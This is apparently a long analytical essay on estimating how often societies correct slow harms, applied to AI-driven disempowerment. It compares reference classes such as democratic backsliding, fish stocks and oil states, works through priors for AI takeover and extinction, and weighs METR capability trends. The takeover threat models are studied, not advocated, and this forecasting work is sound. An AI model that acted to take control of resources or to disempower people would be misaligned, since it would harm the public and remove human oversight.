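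Countries are less suited to this approach. Few have had two long declines, and the first may have left weak courts or a politicised army that made the second longer. Entrenchment carried over from an earlier decline could then look like a permanent difference between countries.

The unemployment studies don't show that V-Dem's pattern is mostly selection. One estimate from Swiss data on job applications is that duration itself causes about 55 percent of the fall in job finding, so the answer is uncertain even for unemployment. Cederlöf and Roman consider their own method more robust, because the Swiss data don't allow the same comparison of each person over time. More importantly, an autocrat has strong reasons to make removal harder every year, while nobody is trying to keep the unemployed out of work, so I expect entrenchment to matter more in politics than in job search.

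However, some political evidence supports selection. In V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, autocracies appear to last longer than democracies. Chong and Gradstein (2026) found in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* that this advantage largely disappears once they account for historical composition. They studied the durability of whole regimes, so the result doesn't explain the ten-year pattern, but it shows that a difference in the mix of cases can look like entrenchment.

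### Institutions that were weak before AI

The first invented example assumes that institutions work well until a harm damages them. Kulveit and colleagues also start from societies that are broadly tolerable. A 2026 objection is that institutions and the public's ability to understand problems had already declined before AI, and that this decline would make dependence on AI spread faster and become harder to reverse.

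The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other evidence concerns whether people can recognise a harm at all. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy bands rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, and a few companies have come to own much of the country's media.

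This evidence shows real problems, but literacy and media ownership are only rough signs of whether a society can correct a harm. Gilens and Page's data also cover years when American asbestos use was falling steeply and the country tightened its fisheries law. Some harms can evidently be corrected even when citizens have little influence over most policy.

The objection is a reason to lower the forecast only if institutions are weaker now than they were in the typical past case. If American government favoured elites just as much in 1950, the historical correction rate already reflects that, and lowering it further for AI would count the same weakness twice.

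To allow for the objection, coders would have to record the condition of institutions at the start as well as what the harm was likely to do to them. The 100 harms from the first example might divide like this:

| Effect of the harm | Institutions strong at the start | Institutions already weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them as they were | 45 of 50 corrected (90%) | 11 of 20 corrected (55%) |
| Weakens them | 5 of 20 corrected (25%) | 1 of 10 corrected (10%) |

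With q still at 0.9, the forecast is 31.5 percent if AI arrives where institutions are strong and 14.5 percent if it arrives where they are already weak, compared with the original 26 percent. But the group with the worst prospects now has just ten harms, only one of which was corrected, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its correction rate runs from about 2 to 40 percent.

Gradual disempowerment covers only influence that people lose to AI, so dating it from the 1980s would stretch the term too far. It would also make it already a long-running harm with poor prospects. Earlier decline is better recorded as a starting condition. AI can't have caused damage that came before it, so conditioning on that damage also avoids the problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

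Coders would need to judge old and new institutions by the same standard, which is difficult when they know today's failures from the news and those of 1925 from a short history. V-Dem's ratings would help, since they use the same scale for every period. But the ratings cover courts and elections much better than they cover whether the public can recognise a slow harm, so that part of the objection would need a separate measure.

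## Reference-class tennis: rival comparison cases for AI

Careful coding can sort slow harms into fair groups, but this only helps people who agree that slow harms are the right comparison for AI. Others would compare AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, or the arrival of humans among the other animals. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, and people can usually find it easy to prefer the comparison that supports what they already thought.

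### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), named this problem "reference class tennis". He was arguing with people who used past cases to forecast what would happen if an AI became able to improve itself. They put such an AI in very different classes:

- A commenter called taw chose beliefs that a new world is coming. These had allegedly never come true, so taw dismissed this one too.
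- The economist Robin Hanson chose jumps in the rate of growth, namely animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected the next jump to make the economy double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Anyone who expects things to go on much as before would then look far too conservative.

Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled one of these classes and not the others. The outcome will seem to justify choosing that class, even if nobody had a good reason to choose it in advance.

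*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), a LessWrong post, describes a slightly different game, in which the two sides argue over whether a particular example belongs in the class. Even when they agree on the examples, they may disagree about how to forecast from them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson suggested forecasting contact with aliens from past examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advanced. Forecasts of democratic recovery involve the same choice, since an optimist will prefer the reversal rate since 1994 to the lower rate for the whole period since 1900.

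### When past cases are good evidence

Some of the best evidence for using past cases comes from a study, described by Yudkowsky, in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students also said one day before. Yudkowsky compares the new essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel. He thinks past cases justify this much confidence only if the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other and similar forces are at work in all of them.

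The class of slow harms might pass the first part of this test quite easily. Leaded petrol, Atlantic halibut and Hungarian elections have so little in common that AI-driven disempowerment may not stand out among them. But such a varied class probably fails the second part, because the causes of a recovery in halibut stocks have little to do with the causes of an autocrat's removal. Adding cases that are more varied still would make AI look less unusual without making the correction rate more informative.

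Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and suggested looking at the track record of other people who had used them. This seems fair, because someone who rejects every reference class still needs some way to forecast, and it may not have a better record.

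In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff defends reference classes as "a start rather than an end to the conversation". He argues that some rival classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or low forecast. He would start with a figure from the reference classes, then adjust it according to how much each argument about AI should change the odds.

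Suppose two people start from a 40 percent chance of correction, or odds of 2 to 3. One of them finds evidence that AI is weakening the courts, and thinks such evidence is twice as likely to appear if correction will fail as if it will succeed. That halves the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance. The other person can dispute the 40 percent or the factor of two, and arguing about either would be more useful than arguing about whether AI is "really" like electricity.

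Knowing why past cases turned out as they did sometimes makes it unnecessary to argue over the reference class. *The Outside View isn't magic* uses the example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for their test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. People who know only that such schemes tend to fail could argue at length about whether a central bank that targets national output will fail too. If they know why the schemes fail, they can see that the bank is less likely to fail, because no shoe factory would falsify its own sales to shift the national total.

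Dividing slow harms by whether they weaken the institutions that correct them is an attempt to do the same thing. But a test-score scheme can fail within a few years, and people can then see what went wrong. The explanation for AI remains much less certain because no state has yet stopped needing its people.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not predicting a small effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have typically had unpredictable effects on society.

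They argue that change will be gradual mainly because people and organisations take decades to adjust to a technology of this kind. An O'Reilly interview on the subject describes adaptation as the slowest stage, since whole industries and sometimes laws have to change. Early attempts to electrify factories, for example, brought little advantage.

Slow adoption would give society time to respond, but that doesn't mean it will respond well. Cars took decades to spread, and the world took 96 years to stop putting lead in their fuel. People can also adapt to a harm by getting used to it. A society that lost its influence over the course of 50 years and then got used to the loss would have adapted to AI without correcting the harm.

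*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, accepts the comparison with past technological revolutions but argues that the largest ones harmed most of the people they first affected. By its account, farming gave people more food but worse health and shorter lives for about ten thousand years. Industrialisation raised death rates in the mid-1800s, especially among children, until better sanitation began to offset the damage. The essay doesn't dispute that later generations benefited enormously.

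Both sides could therefore be right about industrialisation, because one is mainly describing the long run and the other the people who lived through the change. The rate of correction depends on the deadline. The essay puts the harmful phase of industrialisation at close to 100 years. Society corrected neither harm within 50 years, and only one of the two within 150. Employers and governments also needed people throughout, which may not be true with AI, so even an agreed history of industrialisation could make correction look too easy.

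### How the essay chose its examples

The essay admits that farming and industry may be misleading examples because they inspired its argument. To widen the sample, its author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. ChatGPT listed farming, writing, metalworking (especially iron), fossil-fuelled industry, and, as a single item, electricity, computing and telecommunications.

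This was a reasonable way to find cases, since the question didn't mention harm. The follow-up was much worse because it asked whether there was "a plausible case" that each technology had been bad for most of the people it affected in the near term, and ChatGPT supplied one for all five. In a footnote, the author calls this an "admittedly leading question" and explains that an earlier, neutral version produced answers that ignored the negatives. The author also notes that ChatGPT had information about their previous work, which could have biased its answers further.

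One could probably make a plausible case both for and against most large technologies, so asking for only one side can't show how many were harmful. Even if all five revolutions had been harmful, the 95 percent lower limit on the rate would be only 55 percent, and five cases spread over ten thousand years are hardly a random sample.

Electricity looks like one of the weakest cases on the list. One commenter argued that people who got electricity and telephones benefited quickly, with fewer side effects for everyone else. The author agreed that electrification was arguable, but considered it a much smaller revolution without information technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of normal technology, so both sides have a reason to argue about how to count it.

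The essay also lists technologies that helped people almost immediately: vaccines, sanitation and infection control, and perhaps refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. Adding these six to ChatGPT's five would lower the harmful share from 100 to 45 percent. A bicycle isn't a revolution on the scale of farming, but the essay also leaves out fire and language, whose long-term effects it considers probably good. It says there is no data on how those transitions went and admits that excluding them may be cheating.

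ChatGPT suggested adding the printing press to the beneficial group, and the author refused because religious wars and propaganda came before mass literacy. A commenter then argued that even sanitation had caused poverty in countries where it arrived before modern farming. The author wanted to see evidence for that.

These examples may reflect a real pattern. The essay suggests that technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first, while those that directly meet a need tend to help everyone. AI would mostly be the first kind. But the author arrived at this explanation after seeing which examples were good and bad, so it needs testing on other technologies. The essay draws a fairly modest conclusion, giving 2 to 1 odds that, if superintelligent AI leads to a reasonably good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a period when AI was clearly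 harmful on balance.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the comparison with electricity. It argues that earlier technologies complemented human thinking, whereas AI imitates it and may therefore need a new category. It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between the spread of generative AI and that of personal computers. Forty percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years, against 20 percent for PCs within three, but most used it infrequently and it cost far less to try. The reply argues that social media, search and smartphones are better comparisons, and these took off in years rather than decades.

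A new category has no past cases and so no base rate, but the reply soon turns to history. It cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who lost to a computer in 1997 and then argued that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the human partner had become useless. This helps illustrate how people might lose their place in a joint system, but it is only one example, and its outcome was already known when the reply used it.

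### Freitas-Groff's list of classes

Freitas-Groff tried to make the choice of classes more open by listing many of them together. The paper estimates the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction, and the share of humanity's current resources that such AI will control. These estimates are priors, or starting points that people should adjust as they consider other evidence. The paper won a $37,500 second prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

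Across the classes and ways of combining them, the prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the prior for control of resources from 5 to 60 percent. The table gives the weighted average for each class over 50 years.

| Reference class | Extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.005% | – |
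| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

Some of these numbers don't fit their columns exactly. For instance, the 13.7 percent is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff uses as a substitute for a share of resources.

Freitas-Groff weighted estimates equally by default but gave less weight to those that largely repeated each other. He sometimes departed from this when a class seemed especially relevant. Across classes, he gave the most weight to the arrival of newly capable species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest. Readers can copy his spreadsheet and change the weights.

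Within the species class, the same extinctions can produce very different rates. Half of all megafauna species, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived, which gives a rate of 50 percent if humans are the only relevant species. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is 6.25 percent. Averaging over all 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent.

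The forecast also depends on whether we measure time in calendar years or by the amount of thinking done. Humans caused hardly any extinctions in their first 50 years, so a forecast in calendar years would be close to zero. But a superhuman AI might do as much thinking in 50 years as humans have done in their whole history, in which case the full rate would apply. Freitas-Groff weights the two measures equally.

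The rate for earlier inventions depends heavily on what one assumes before looking at the record, because none of them has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption that works like having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

1 / (2n + 2)

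Counting ten broad categories of invention gives an estimate of 4.5 percent, while counting 91 inventions separately gives about 0.5 percent. Another common starting assumption, that all rates are equally likely, would raise the first estimate to 8.3 percent. As with leaded petrol, the choice of what to count as one case can change the estimate more than new evidence does.

The type of average affects the overall result most. Suppose one class gives a 10 percent chance and another gives 0.001 percent. The arithmetic mean (their sum divided by two) is about 5 percent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff's combined estimate for extinction over 50 years is 3.75 percent with an arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent with a geometric mean of the odds, a more than hundredfold difference.

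How much of the world's resources governments control depends largely on what control means. In Freitas-Groff's data on the power of governments, governments own about 9 percent of the world's assets, but 99.9 percent of people are citizens of some state. A reader could defend either figure as the measure of control.

Publishing the inputs lets other people check them. The table gives 30.5 percent for AI systems, but the seven estimates listed for that figure run from 52 to 69 percent. The figure must therefore reflect a further adjustment or a mistake, and a reader who saw only the final range would never notice the discrepancy.

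Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall somewhere between the two ranges. Extinction is too narrow a measure, and AI control of resources is too broad because it could leave people better off. Almost any forecast would still fit between the two ranges. The classes also measure how often something gained power or did damage, but not how often its victims recovered. The extinction of the mammoths is weak evidence about how well courts and elections work, because mammoths had neither.

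### How to make the choice fairer

The two sides could agree on criteria before looking at the outcomes. In the normal-technology exchange, they might have included every technology that changed the work of at least a quarter of a country's people within a century, and judged each by the life expectancy and wages of the first two generations. A historian with no stake in the argument could then have made the list. It would probably have included electricity but not bicycles, regardless of how that affected the result. But everyone already knows roughly how industrialisation went, so people could still choose criteria with the answer in mind, and blind coding has the same weakness with famous cases.

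Reporting every class with its rate, as Freitas-Groff does, makes it harder to hide the unfavourable ones, but people can still add classes. An optimist could split "successful environmental treaties" into five classes and make a high rate of correction look like the usual result. The lowest and highest rates also depend on which classes somebody thought of, so they aren't the ends of a confidence interval. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction spans a factor of more than 1,600, so its main use is to show what drives the disagreement.

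A forecaster can also weight reference classes by their similarity to AI and state the criteria. These might include whether the past cases weakened the institutions that correct harms, affected the whole world, and made people less necessary to those in power. Classes that match on more criteria get more weight. The forecast still depends heavily on the weights, but an opponent can see which similarities the forecaster considers important and dispute them.

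*Multitudinous outside views* (2020), a LessWrong post by an experienced forecaster, recommends consulting several reference classes. One commenter wanted a rational way to weight them and worried that the set of possible classes had no clear limits. The author replied that weights weren't really the answer, because a forecaster needs a model of the situation to know which classes are useful. For example, Tesla's share price had been between $200 and $1,000 for most of the previous year, but that range was little help for forecasting once the price had reached $1,800.

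To forecast share prices, the author used option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share's price to move. In a forecasting tournament, this did much better than the models some other forecasters had built from past prices. People can learn such methods because questions about prices come up often and are soon answered.

Scoring classes on past forecasts would bring some of this discipline to slow harms. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a correction as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose forecasts based on three classes put the correction rate for ten later harms at 80, 40 and 20 percent, and societies correct four of them. The forecasts score 0.40, 0.24 and 0.28. The first is clearly worse, but the gap between the other two is too small to mean much with ten cases. Even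 a good score would show only that forecasts based on a class were accurate for other slow harms, and AI might be an exception.

### Many predictions and a single prediction

Roth and Tolbert (2025) show in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that statistics can do considerably more when there are many predictions to check. They distinguish choosing a reference class for one individual from choosing between models that make predictions about thousands of people.

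They illustrate the individual problem with a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. Of 1,000 people there, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if he is a typical spectator, 10 percent if he is a typical scout and 33 percent if he is a typical Canadian.

Taken literally, these numbers settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, but only ten people paid, so someone belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 11 people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended. Combining classes can sometimes reveal more than choosing between them, although real data rarely make this possible.

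For the problem at scale, Roth and Tolbert imagine a hospital with two models that predict which patients will need to return. Both models match the actual rates in every group that the hospital has checked, but they disagree about many individual patients. A procedure from earlier work by Roth and others can reconcile them:

1. Find the patients for whom the predictions differ by more than a set amount, and separate those for whom the first model is higher from those for whom the second is higher.
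2. Take the larger of these groups and treat it as a new reference class.
3. Compare both models with what actually happened to patients in that group. The models' average predictions differ, so at least one must be wrong.
4. Correct the wrong model and repeat until the two rarely disagree.

Suppose the models predict return rates of 30 and 50 percent for the group, and the actual rate is 45 percent. The hospital would raise the first model's predictions for those patients by 15 points. Each such correction lowers a model's Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. In one example, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two reasonably accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

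The models could then agree about nearly everyone and still be wrong about a particular patient. Roth and Tolbert say that no amount of data removes the individual problem. Buchholz suggested that neural networks might sometimes get around it, but Roth and Tolbert disagree because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person.

An optimist might give humanity a 70 percent chance of recovering from AI-driven disempowerment, and a pessimist 20 percent. Each is predicting a single outcome, and there is no large group of similar worlds in which to check them. They could test their views on past slow harms, but a sample of 100 might include only 25 on which they strongly disagreed. The observed correction rate for those 25 would have a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, so it could reveal only a large mistake. This test also assumes that the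 cases are drawn at random from one population, as in Yudkowsky's barrel, and AI may not belong to that population.

Forecasters could still test their reference classes on smaller questions about AI that can be checked in many cases. They could predict, for each of 40 countries, whether labour's share of income will fall by a stated amount within three years, or whether a regulator that restricts an AI system will still be enforcing the restriction two years later. A class that repeatedly did badly on such questions would deserve less weight. But the results would mostly cover the early stages of disempowerment, when people still have most of their influence, and a class that gives accurate forecasts then could give inaccurate ones once institutions have begun to weaken.

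## A worked estimate for AI-driven disempowerment

Four samples of slow harms are documented well enough to compare. For each sample, the table uses the version that comes closest to giving a rate of correction.

| | Warnings | Fish stocks | Democracies | Oil states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 31 alarms from a 1977 book on American controversies, 18 of them valid | 153 assessed stocks that fell below half their target | Declines in every country V-Dem scores, 1900–2022 | Autocracies with at least $100 of oil and gas per person |
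| Onset | First public warning | Biomass drops below half the target | Index falls by 0.01 in a year and 0.10 in total | Country passes $100, or its government takes control of the revenue |
| Correction | Exposure 80% below its peak for ten years (proposed) | Biomass back at the target | Index regains 0.10, starting within five years of the decline's end | Country becomes a democracy |
| Rate | Nobody has measured it | At most 59% | 98 of 204, or 48% | 27% over 20 years |
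| Missing cases | Workplace hazards, and alarms that never made the news | Stocks that nobody assesses | Slides that stopped before 0.10, and 40 unfinished declines | States that could run without workers or soldiers |
| Effect on correcting institutions | Varies by harm | Mostly leaves them intact | Damages them directly | Makes the government need taxpayers less |

These rates don't show which harm societies correct most often. The fish figure, from Neubauer and colleagues, is a snapshot of how many stocks could have been healthy when the study ended, while the oil figure adds up a yearly rate from 1981 to 2002. The rates also depend on the onset rules. A fish sample that began at the stricter threshold Branch and colleagues use for collapse would contain only the worst cases and probably show a lower rate.

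All four samples leave out harms that nobody recorded. The fish and democracy samples both suggest that acting early helps. Neubauer had expected stocks with a long history of overfishing to have more trouble recovering, and told Rutgers University that the results were "a bit of a surprise", although recovery still depended on cutting fishing quickly.

The last row of the table probably matters most for a forecast about AI. Democracies and oil states are closer than fish stocks to the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and only the democracy sample has both many cases and a published list of which ones ended well.

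### A protocol to register in advance

A team that wanted a better estimate of the rate could preregister its rules by publishing them, with a date, before looking up any outcomes. The numbers below are suggestions, and the team could reasonably change them, but only before collecting data.

1. A harm is eligible if it builds up over at least five years, affects at least a million people and is real on present evidence. Sudden accidents are not eligible.
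2. The frame is a set of lists that people published before most of the outcomes were known, such as the 200 or more episodes behind the 1977 book. The team takes every eligible harm or a random sample, and adds no famous cases.
3. Onset is the year of the first published warning. Somebody who takes no part in judging outcomes looks it up.
4. The unit is one harm in the country whose list named it. A second analysis treats each harm as a single worldwide case.
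5. The lenient threshold for correction is a fall to half the peak that lasts five years. The strict threshold is a fall of 80 percent that lasts ten years and results from deliberate action within the affected society.
6. The team reports the share corrected within 10, 25 and 50 years of onset.
7. Two coders judge how each harm was likely to affect correcting institutions, using only documents from before onset and without knowing the outcome.
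8. A harm that is still running counts for as long as somebody has observed it, and the team also reports the rate if every open case fails and if every one succeeds. Harms that ended because a society collapsed form a separate group.
9. The panel that settles these rules includes at least two people who expect society to correct AI-driven disempowerment and two who don't. Each writes down in advance the rate they expect and the result that would change their mind about AI.

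The fifth rule is to count changes in the harm, not official responses. In the early 1990s, Canada closed its northern cod fishery after the stock collapsed, which put tens of thousands of people out of work. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance and prospects for rebuilding* calls this perhaps the most influential event in fisheries in 50 years. The closure was drastic, but under the protocol it would count as a correction only once the cod had returned.

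The thresholds also affect how soon we can tell whether a harm was corrected within a given horizon. If a warning dates from 1971 and the harm first falls by 80 percent in 2021, it has met the 50-year deadline, but nobody will know until 2031 whether the fall has lasted. Judging the longest horizon also requires long records. Hutchings studied 90 fish stocks up to 15 years after they declined, which would cover the first horizon but not the other two.

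With 100 harms, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The team could tell a rate of 30 percent from one of 60, but could conclude little after dividing the sample by effect on institutions.

The ninth rule is meant to stop either side from rejecting the sample after seeing the result. It probably won't make the panel agree about AI.

### Putting an interval around one rate

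Until such a study is done, the best starting point is the 98 reversals that Nord and colleagues counted among 204 finished declines. A beta-binomial model puts an interval around the reversal rate. It treats each decline as having the same unknown chance of reversal, and uses a beta distribution to describe which values of that chance are plausible.

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). The estimate starts with both set to 1, which makes every reversal rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Each reversal adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. After 98 reversals and 106 failures, a is 99 and b is 107. The mean is then 48 percent, and 95 percent of the distribution lies between 41 and 55 percent.

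That interval is too narrow, because the declines aren't independent. The 98 reversals come from only 65 countries, and many of the European ones happened at the end of the Second World War. If the 204 declines carry as much information as 102 independent ones (an assumed figure), the interval widens to 39–58 percent.

The choice of what to count matters much more:

| What counts | Corrected | Share | 95% interval |
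|---|---|---|---|
| Any reversal that V-Dem recognises | 98 of 204 | 48% | 41–55% |
| Reversal complete within ten years | 73 of 204 | 36% | 30–43% |
| Reversal without liberation from a foreign occupier | 87 of 204 | 43% | 36–50% |
| Reversal that ends in a democracy | 50 of 204 | 25% | 19–31% |
| Reversal that ends in a democracy and lasts five years | about 18 of 204 | 9% | 6–14% |
| Only declines that began in democracies | about 46 of 99 | 46% | 37–56% |
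| The same, without liberation from a foreign occupier | about 40 of 99 | 40% | 31–50% |

The ten-year row comes from the start and end dates that Nord and colleagues give for each reversal. Its rate is a minimum, since a country may have regained most of what it lost some years before its recovery ended. All 98 reversals were over within 17 years, so the rates at 25 and 50 years are both 48 percent. V-Dem's five-year limit excludes late recoveries, so the identical rates don't show that countries never recover after 17 years.

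The foreign-liberation rows count liberated countries as uncorrected instead of removing them. Nord and colleagues name only the declines that countries reversed, so nobody can use their list to remove occupied countries that failed to recover. Removing only those that did recover would select on the outcome.

The figure of 18 lasting recoveries is approximate. Applying the 82 percent reported by Bianchi and colleagues to their 19 democratic recoveries before 1994 gives 15 or 16, and the two lasting recoveries since then bring the total to about 18. If the nine recent recoveries with too little follow-up all last, the share rises from 9 to 13 percent.

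Changing the class to declines that began in democracies hardly affects the correction rate. The rate for oil states is 27 percent, compared with 48 percent for V-Dem's declines, but most of that gap comes from different definitions of correction. The oil figure counts only countries that became democracies, and by that definition the rate for V-Dem's declines is 25 percent.

### Letting small groups borrow from large ones

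Some of the most relevant groups are very small. For instance, none of the seven oil producers that were undemocratic in 1960 has become an established democracy, but seven cases alone are too few to conclude that the correction rate is zero.

Partial pooling gives a weighted average of a group's own rate and the overall one. It does this by adding some imaginary cases to each group, and these have the average correction rate of all the groups. If p is that average and m is the number of imaginary cases, the estimate for a group is:

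(corrected + m × p) / (cases + m)

The next table uses assumed values of 45 percent for p and 20 for m. The figure for warnings is also assumed, because nobody has followed the warnings up. The definitions of correction differ between the samples, so the table only illustrates the method.

| Sample | Own rate | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Oil states | 0 of 7 (0%) | 33% |
| Warnings (assumed) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 55% |
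| Fish stocks | At most 91 of 153 (59%) | 58% |
| Democracies | 98 of 204 (48%) | 48% |

The 20 imaginary cases change the estimate for oil states a lot because they outnumber the seven real ones, but they barely change the estimate for democracies.

A higher m means assuming the groups are more alike. Setting m to 20 assumes that a typical group's true rate is about 11 percentage points from the average. If m were 5, that distance would be 20 points and the estimate for oil states would fall to 19 percent. If m were 50, the distance would be 7 points and the estimate would be 39 percent. Four groups are too few to estimate m from how much their rates vary.

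Partial pooling can also give false reassurance if it combines harms that weaken the institutions that could correct them with harms that don't. It would be better to pool oil states with declining democracies and leave out fish stocks.

### Seventeen doublings in five years

People carried out all the democratic declines in V-Dem's record, and at a human pace. Nord and colleagues found that in the average reversal, recovery began about five years after the decline started, and the whole episode took about nine. These averages understate how long correction takes, because they leave out the countries that never recovered.

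AI systems are changing faster than that. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures progress by the length of task a system can complete. A 50 percent time horizon of two hours means that a system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

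Five years contain about 17 doubling periods. If the trend continued, the tasks AI systems could complete would become roughly 100,000 times as long. A law that took two years to pass would come into force nearly seven doublings after it was drafted, when AI systems could complete tasks about 100 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Opponents of an elected autocrat don't usually have this problem, because an autocrat may control more courts after two years in office but is still one politician with a limited number of loyal officials.

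Because AI is progressing quickly, society may have less time to correct AI-driven disempowerment than it has had to correct backsliding, which makes preparation more valuable. Bianchi and colleagues recommend protecting institutions before anybody attacks them, as Germany did in 2024 when it wrote the structure of its constitutional court into the constitution. Such a rule is already in force when a decline begins, so it doesn't depend on a fast response.

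But the 17 doublings don't measure disempowerment. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. People can also keep their influence over work that AI could do, or lose it to AI that does the work badly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could happen without any single transformative advance in AI, so a slower trend on METR's tests would not rule out that loss.

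Other researchers have looked at how much weight METR's numbers can bear:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If that also holds for the 3.6-month figure, five years contain between 15 and 19 doublings. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace that would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.
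- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 turned out to be much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doublings are therefore not equal steps in difficulty.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

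A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If the gap stayed constant, AI would reach each level in real work about 18 months later than estimated, which would give society a little more time but would not slow the trend. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing. If so, the length of tasks AI can do in real workplaces is increasing more slowly than on the tests, and 17 doublings in five years would be too many.

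The trend also might not last. Jedlička criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Strikes, regulation or a shortage of money could slow AI down, and the first two would be part of the correction.

### How much a shorter window would matter

Nobody has shown how many doublings it would take before people could no longer recover their influence. But we can use the historical dates to count how many past reversals would have met a given deadline. Of the 87 reversals that didn't depend on liberation from a foreign occupier, 65 were complete within ten years and 27 within five.

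Of the declines that began in democracies, 40 percent were reversed without a liberator. If the same proportions hold for these declines, the rate would have been about 30 percent if the opportunity to recover had closed after ten years, and about 12 percent if it had closed after five. The deadlines are assumptions, so these figures show only how a given deadline would change the rate.

A faster harm might provoke a faster response, because people notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. Some of the quickest reversals in the list followed coups, including one in Argentina that began in 1962 and was over by 1964. But a short-lived coup leaves most institutions working. In the seven cases where a country ended up well below its starting point, the decline had lasted 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.9 years for all reversals. In the bad case for AI, the harm would be as fast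 as a coup and as thorough as a long decline, and the list offers little evidence about that combination.

### How far AI could help

AI might also speed up correction, partly by making slow harms easier to monitor. An AI system that could read every permit, budget and court ruling in a country might notice a shift in influence years before a human researcher did. Kulveit and colleagues say that preventing disempowerment will require more data, new fundamental research, regulation and international coordination. AI could plausibly help a lot with the data and research.

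So far, though, AI is strongest on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether citizens still have a meaningful say over their government is much more like these tasks than like fixing a program. Models are improving quickly, so this weakness may be temporary, but a society that relies on AI to notice disempowerment needs the models to get better at such judgments before the harm occurs.

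Some parts of correction also happen on fixed schedules. A lawyer with an AI assistant might prepare a case in a day instead of a month, but the next election could still be four years away. Companies and governments that gain from disempowerment would also have the same tools, and probably more money to spend on them. On net, AI tools could help correction a lot or not at all.

### Combining the base rate with evidence about AI

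A forecaster can start with the historical odds of correction and multiply them by a factor for each way in which AI differs from the past cases:

forecast odds = historical odds × factor 1 × factor 2

Each factor is the odds of correction in cases with some feature divided by the odds in otherwise similar cases without it. A factor of 1 means the feature makes no difference, and a factor below 1 means it makes correction less likely.

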